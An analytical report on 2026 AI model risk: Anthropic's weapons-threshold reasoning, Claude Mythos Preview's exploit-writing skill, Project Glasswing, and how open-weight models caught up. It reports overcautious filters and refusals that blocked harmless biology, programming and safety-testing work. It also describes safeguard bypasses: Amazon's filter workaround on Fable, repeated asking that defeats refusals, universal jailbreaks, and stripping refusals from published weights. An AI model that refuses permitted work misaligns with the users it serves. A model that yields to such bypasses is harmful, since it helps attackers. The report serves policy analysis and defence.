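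For novel weapons, Anthropic still based its argument on the model's inability. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 because it could not replace the scarce specialists described in the definition.

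This argument was already becoming harder to make. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its judgement on CB-2 "much less clear" than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under Anthropic's definition, a model could give that help and still fall below the threshold, because it can speed up a team's work a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had narrowed the definition to cover only the replacement of experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help someone develop a new weapon.

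Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work with Mythos on a research problem involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos.

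The quality of the reports was less impressive, with none scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how original a small variation on existing work was. It was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at telling which technical details mattered. A team with a good specialist could correct for that, but would also have less need for a model to replace one.

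Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what score would have counted as crossing it. Each model does a little better than the last, and he doubted that this method would give warning of the one that does much better. The Arcadia Impact reviewers had made a similar complaint about DeepMind, which had not stated in advance what result would defeat its safety case. Without such a statement, a developer can decide that any modest improvement falls just short of the threshold.

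### Filters, vetted users, monitoring and locked-up weights

Four main kinds of safeguards replaced inability as a source of safety. Classifiers block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Access controls let vetted researchers use abilities that the public can't. Monitoring is meant to detect patterns of misuse that a single conversation might not reveal, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its defences. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights.

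Protecting the weights is especially important among the four safeguards because a thief who copies the weights avoids the other three. It is also the hardest safeguard for an outsider to check.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it used filters that passed requests about certain risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests because the company had set them cautiously. In effect, Anthropic was bringing back limited ability for a few subjects, although the more capable model was still running on its computers.

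*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce the number of harmless requests they caught. The company continued to bar dual-use work (research that could serve either medicine or weapons) in fields such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the blocks Anthropic removed were mistakes, the change made the model more useful with little loss of safety. But outsiders can't tell from the percentage whether they were, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

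Anthropic applies expanded biology safeguards to Opus 5.5, although it judges the model to be below CB-2. These safeguards restrict dual-use research as well as obvious attempts to make weapons. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower safeguards because Anthropic considers them much less able to help with novel weapons. That seems a sensible way to limit the inconvenience to biologists, if Anthropic has measured the difference correctly.

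In September, Anthropic published five cases, found through monitoring, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out that the company had blocked this work although no law required it to. She also found gaps in the rules on DNA screening and risky research, which would matter whichever AI model a scientist used.

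Showing that safeguards are adequate is harder than showing that a model lacked the ability to help, because testers have to estimate what attackers will try, and attackers learn from each other's failures. Anthropic says it expects its protections against known weapons to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the industry, but it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Overall, it estimated that the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons was "low but not negligible" for Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards in place.

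### The same model without its safeguards

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, which it would not need to do if the model were too weak to be dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing useful biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

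An estimate of the risk from Fable therefore doesn't apply to another model that does equally well on biology tests. A rival might run such a model with weaker filters, or publish its weights with no biological safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI could say that its models weren't capable of severe harm even without safeguards, and the same would have been true of any model that was no more capable. By late 2026 models with similar scores could pose very different risks, depending on who ran them and what safeguards they used.

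Anthropic's filters still make an attack harder as long as Claude is better than the alternatives, and an attacker who tries Claude first may attract attention. But an attacker Claude refuses can switch to another model. Once an equally capable model is available without safeguards, stricter safeguards on Claude will do little to stop an attack.

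## Claude Mythos Preview: what withholding one model achieved

On 7 April 2026, before it sold one model as both Fable and Mythos, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at breaking into software. Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release. Selected organisations would use the model to repair important software before other developers built similar models.

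Most limits on an AI system protect people only from that system. Anthropic hoped that withholding Claude Mythos Preview would also protect people from models that other companies had not yet built.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. An attacker who finds a vulnerability still has to build the exploit. Modern software has several layers of defence, so a serious attack often has to combine several vulnerabilities.

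Defenders mostly need to find flaws, because they can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it, while attackers need to do both. A model that is good only at finding flaws therefore helps defenders more, provided defenders search as hard as attackers do. If the model can also write exploits, it gives attackers a skill that used to be scarce.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was mainly good at finding software flaws. In March, Anthropic reported spending about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have it turn Firefox flaws into attacks, and two attempts worked. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same experiment with the new model produced 181 working exploits. The experiment left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer,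 so these exploits alone could not have taken over an ordinary user's machine. In a separate case, however, the model combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause, from level one (a basic crash) to level five (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level three once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

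The model also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

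Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which all the leading developers are pursuing. Other developers were therefore likely to produce similar models even if they did not set out to build a hacking tool.

Outsiders couldn't check most of these findings in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents that it promised to release later. The hashes let it prove that it already had the documents in April, but until it releases them, nobody else can judge how serious the flaws were.

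### Who got to use it

One of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Claude Mythos Preview was its ability to write exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were most worried that the model could assemble complete attacks. Anthropic also lacked filters that could reliably block the most dangerous requests, and it planned to try new ones on a less capable model first.

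Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic would add about 150 organisations.

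The choice of partners made sense for reducing ecosystem risk. A flaw in Linux or Windows affects everyone who uses that system, so fixing it also protects people with no connection to Glasswing, whichever model an attacker uses. The benefit depended on the partners finding the flaws that attackers would otherwise find, and on the fixes reaching users' computers in time.

### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

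The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field already improving rapidly. It was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks without human help.

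About a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up. *Firefox zero day* reports that it passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and also had a restricted cybersecurity version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak. If the two models were equal, Anthropic was withholding an ability that people could already get elsewhere.

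Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a reason for the apparent tie in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had received a much stronger one. Several of the tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models. The AI Security Institute later retested a newer version, which completed the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

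Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them measures of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three. These estimates are rough, and their 90% confidence intervals overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview, 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5).

The gap was clearer on ExploitBench, a harder test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview gained full control of that software through 21 of the flaws. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one did so twice when using its developer's own software. Anthropic ran the tests on the Claude models, but the researchers who built ExploitBench checked the results.

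Anthropic's lead at finding flaws is much less certain. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than it looks, because Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

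The security startup Aisle said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction to the model "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results (Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*).

Recognising a flaw in a passage of code already picked out for you is easier than finding it in a whole program, though. A fair comparison would give the small model the whole program and count its false alarms as well as its successes. Aisle's result is still encouraging for defenders who weren't invited into Glasswing, because they can divide a large program into pieces and run many cheap models on them at once. But attackers can do the same, which casts some doubt on the value of withholding Mythos Preview.

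The maintainers of curl, software for transferring data, had used several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and a heavily checked one, so the result mainly shows that older tools had left little there to find.

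Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains why that advantage matters. Only months earlier, open-source projects had known AI bug reports mostly as plausible nonsense that took seconds to produce and far longer to check. More accurate reports leave maintainers more time to fix flaws.

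### Nine weeks to Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said the model behind both was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable's filters sent risky requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. They covered hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing one.

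Anthropic had also changed its terms for business customers. Under *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it had to keep all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Fable cost $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in a Glasswing update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Eighteen days later, it said its own were "now robust enough for a general release." Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from giving only a handful of organisations access to selling a public version.

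Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable because it had become more confident in its guardrails (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Some evidence supported that confidence. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Outsiders had then searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

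The change may also have been smaller than the 18 days suggest. Anthropic said in its May update that it hoped to release a model of this class "in the near future," so the new safeguards were probably well advanced by then. Anthropic also technically kept to its April announcement, since it released Fable 5 and not Mythos Preview.

But the danger that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview remained. The new model was at least as good at hacking, and many of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed in late May. Anthropic had kept nearly everyone from using Mythos Preview in April, but in June it released the new model to everyone and relied on filters to stop them from using its most dangerous skills.

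Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release. GPT-5.5 was already on sale, and Nolan noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much this affected the decision, because better filters could also explain the timing.

The new arrangement ran into trouble within three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so on 12 June it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

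Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintained that the bypass had revealed no ability unique to Fable. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write one demonstration of an attack, and every other model Anthropic tried could write it too, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming work more often.

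If Anthropic's account is right, the filters failed only at their outer edge, where the company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. The episode is better evidence about who controls access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Until June, Anthropic alone decided who could use its models. After that, it had to coordinate with the government before it could restore Mythos 5 to all its partners.

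### Ten thousand flaws, and how many fixes?

The best argument for withholding Mythos Preview is that it gave defenders a head start, which they used. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual.

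A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic's update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed, but it did give figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | High or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
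| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers had asked to receive before anyone else checked them. A shortage of people caused most of the drop from 6,202 to 75. Fixing one of these flaws took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The 75 patches were about 2% of the nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic expected the search to yield even if Mythos Preview found nothing more.

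Those figures come from early in the project. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic expected many more fixes within that time. It also thought its count left out some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them. So the figures show that repair was slow to start, but not how much was done by the autumn.

Companies, which can change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to find time, repaired their software much faster. In three weeks, customers using a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. These may have been less serious on average, so the comparison with 75 isn't exact. The tool used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was already selling to the public. For many organisations the main obstacle was probably that nobody had started looking for flaws, and the publicity around Mythos Preview may have helped with that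 as much as the model did.

### Attacks built from the fixes

Even a finished fix can help an attacker, because Firefox's developers work in the open and anyone can see a change to the code before the next version reaches users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap.

In October, Epoch AI researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes into attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer.

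This result is discouraging because Mozilla had taken part in one of the most successful searches with Mythos Preview. The attacks also depended on an unpublished flaw. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, says that Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October after hearing from Epoch AI. Mozilla's search in the spring may have missed it, or it may have entered the code later. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of effort, although a more capable model might succeed.

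A burst of repairs can therefore be risky if users receive them slowly, because attackers can use each published fix to locate the flaw, and Glasswing produced many fixes. Anthropic had seen this danger in its own tests, in which Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. The company's public models could also build some with their safeguards switched off. Leaving the flaws unrepaired would have been worse, since a capable model might have found them without any hint. The remedy is to get fixes to users faster, which depends on how software companies release updates and hardly at all on who has access to Mythos.

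Engineers can also use the time to show that a program lacks certain flaws. In formal verification, they write a mathematical proof that the program has some security property, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is the seL4 operating system kernel, which took experts about 20 person-years to verify.

A proof that software lacks a particular flaw still holds as attackers' models improve, whereas a search can miss a flaw that a better model will find next year. The proof protects the software only if it covers the property that matters and the software runs under the conditions the proof assumes. Those conditions can be narrow. For example, a proof might show only that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size.

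### Publicity, favouritism and time

Many people suspected that "too dangerous to release" was a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted an expert who thought the announcement "smells overhyped," partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that readers should treat documents published with a new model as advertising to customers and investors. Rob Wiblin had made an alarmed video about the model days after its announcement, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities.

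The suspicion was reasonable in April, when Anthropic was the source of nearly all the evidence. It is harder to maintain after the AI Security Institute's tests and Epoch AI's review, at least about the model's ability to write exploits. Anthropic gave up several weeks of general sales, but it also gained a reputation for having the most capable model and supplied that model to some of the world's largest companies. Reviewers found that 90.6% of the serious open-source flaws they checked were real, which matters more here than Anthropic's motives.

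Some of the fears went too far. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who had found that existing models could already do similar work if given longer and more complicated instructions. On this account, Mythos Preview mainly lowered the skill required. That is still dangerous, because far more people can write a short request than can guide a model through a difficult attack.

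The complaint about favouritism is stronger. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to a few major technology companies. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the model's successor, with its approval process and high prices, had widened the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity. A private company had decided whose software would get the best available inspection, and nobody outside the company had a formal right to appeal.

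Equal access for everyone would have included attackers, so somebody had to choose who got it. Picking the makers of widely used software was probably the quickest way to protect the most people. It did less for organisations that run unusual or outdated systems, such as a hospital with old equipment, because Glasswing partners had no reason to inspect those systems. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run this work. In October it instead expanded its own verification programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. This made access available to more people, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

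Anthropic withheld the model to buy time, so it would agree with the remaining criticism that withholding did only that. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they wanted defenders to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, once developers routinely used AI to catch flaws before releasing software, but worried mainly about the period before that.

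The plan therefore depended on how long the period would last, and Anthropic overestimated it. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, on 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on GLM 5.3. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that comparable models "have now arrived." They may not match Mythos Preview exactly, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

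The head start over a downloadable model was then about four months (129 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the Axios report). Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between telling maintainers about a flaw and publishing the details. So the details of a flaw reported on the day of the announcement could still have been unpublished when GLM 5.3 arrived, and Anthropic reported many flaws after that day.

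A company like Cloudflare or Mozilla can find and fix hundreds of flaws in four months, because it controls its own code and can send out updates quickly. A volunteer who already has more bug reports than they can handle needs longer, as does an organisation that installs updates once a year.

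## GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models: when anyone can remove the limits

Anthropic could shut off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because every customer reached the model through services the company controlled. Four days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and nobody can shut that model off, because the people who downloaded it run their own copies.

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers, and improve a filter after someone gets past it. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often remove those refusals easily. Z.ai can still filter and monitor the version of GLM-5.2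 it hosts, but an attacker can avoid those safeguards by running a copy elsewhere.

That leaves the model's limited ability as the main protection against misuse. OpenAI claimed in April 2025 that its models couldn't do severe harm even without safeguards. A company about to publish weights needs this to be true of its own model, and to stay true as users retrain the model and connect it to better tools, because the company can't add safeguards to their copies later.

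### Zero refusals

SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped review DeepMind's safety case, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," since a slightly weaker model that does whatever anyone asks may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

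An unfinished benchmark is poor evidence of how well Opus 4.7 can hack, so the test compares the models' willingness better than their skill. The score of zero also matters less than it seems to, because if GLM-5.2 had refused every task, a determined user could have removed the refusals, and only casual users would have been stopped. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

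Z.ai took more care with the next model, GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai then released the weights under an MIT licence, which allows almost any use or modification (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

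Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and had defended the opposite policy. Even perfect screening would have protected only the copies whose operators kept it on.

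Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI broke through those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every user, whereas if Z.ai released a better-protected GLM-5.3, anyone could keep using GLM-5.2.

### How far behind are open models?

If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, defenders have time to prepare before an open model matches those abilities. Researchers call this delay the capability lag and have measured it in several ways.

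AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one equals and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on about 20 computers that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

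The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently reached a similar result. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* also rates the model's hacking ability as on par with that of Opus 4.6. It rates the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its cybersecurity index showed a lag of six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag in overall ability at around three months.

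The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates, across 17 benchmarks, that open models' lag is about twice as long on benchmarks with secret questions as on those with public questions.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
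| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. AISI counts from one release to another, while for its hacking figure Epoch AI counts back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released on 23 April. Counting from those two releases to about 28 August, when Z.ai's two-week delay ended, gives a lag of four to six months, which agrees with AISI. A lag measured on a particular day also grows until the next good open model appears, so an average over several months will usually be shorter than a figure taken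 just before a release.

The rest comes mostly from the choice of test. Developers can train towards a well-known benchmark, and its questions may leak into the training data by accident. AISI found that open models seem to have more trouble with long tasks than short ones, although it had fewer long tasks and put less weight on them. Open models can also be further behind at one skill than another. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

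The lag varies, but four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for hacking. That may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

### Has an open model matched Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should match it between 7 August and 7 November.

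That assumes Mythos Preview was an ordinary step forward, but Epoch AI had estimated it was about seven months ahead of the trend. Closed models following the trend would reach its level in November, and open models would follow four to seven months later, between March and June 2027. AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

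Uren (2026) was premature in arguing, in Lawfare in late June, that open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. A month later AISI and CAISI tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI whose weights were due for release at the end of July (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

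GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. Fasano and colleagues found that it too could build complete attacks without human help. But it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, below Mythos Preview's 165, and Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for an open model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

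The best evidence of a match came on 8 December, when AISI published its tests of Moonshot's next model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. On a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Neither model got through the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42 and that Kimi refused nothing.

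Ten attempts are too few to compare two models precisely, so the two could still differ a good deal. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at most twice in about 5% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 10% would succeed at least three times in about 7%. AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5 rather than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so a model level with Mythos 5 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview too.

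Moonshot published the weights in November, after promising them by the 4th. The match therefore came about seven months after Anthropic's announcement, at the late end of the predicted window but well before the date projected from the trend. It was also slightly earlier than late November, the earliest date in Anthropic's May forecast.

By then, Martin notes, two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had got through the network that Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to get through. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

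### Good scores and reliable work

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks benchmark scores make open models look better than they are. 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions for mid-2026 quotes him as saying that open labs are "technically very strong at keeping pace on well-established benchmarks." But he finds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

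CAISI found some support for this. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. But NIST reports that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software engineering benchmark, whose questions couldn't have leaked into anyone's training data. The larger lag that AISI found on long attacks points the same way, since a long attack gives an unreliable model more chances to go wrong.

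If Lambert is right, the published lags are too short for people who want a dependable assistant, but they may still be about right for some kinds of crime. A business that uses an agent to do its accounts needs it to work nearly every time, while a criminal who attacks thousands of neglected computers can profit from a model that usually fails. Trying again is also cheap with open models. AISI estimated that one long attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. Failure is riskier against a well-defended company, because a clumsy attempt may alert the security team. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its tests couldn't measure how often an open model would get caught.

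Another post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders who can use the better models, but an open model can do just as much damage to an unpatched computer after a competitor releases something stronger. An open model with the ability of Mythos Preview is less dangerous in December than it would have been in April mainly because people have spent eight months repairing software.

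### Hugging Face's defence

Some of the people making those repairs use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more (The Next Web).

A defender analysing malicious code may ask a model much the same questions as an attacker would. Opus 4.7's refusals hindered even SaferAI's safety testing. Z.ai makes this argument too, telling Baptista and Chen that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to those a few closed developers select. The volunteers whom Project Glasswing left out would probably want this access too.

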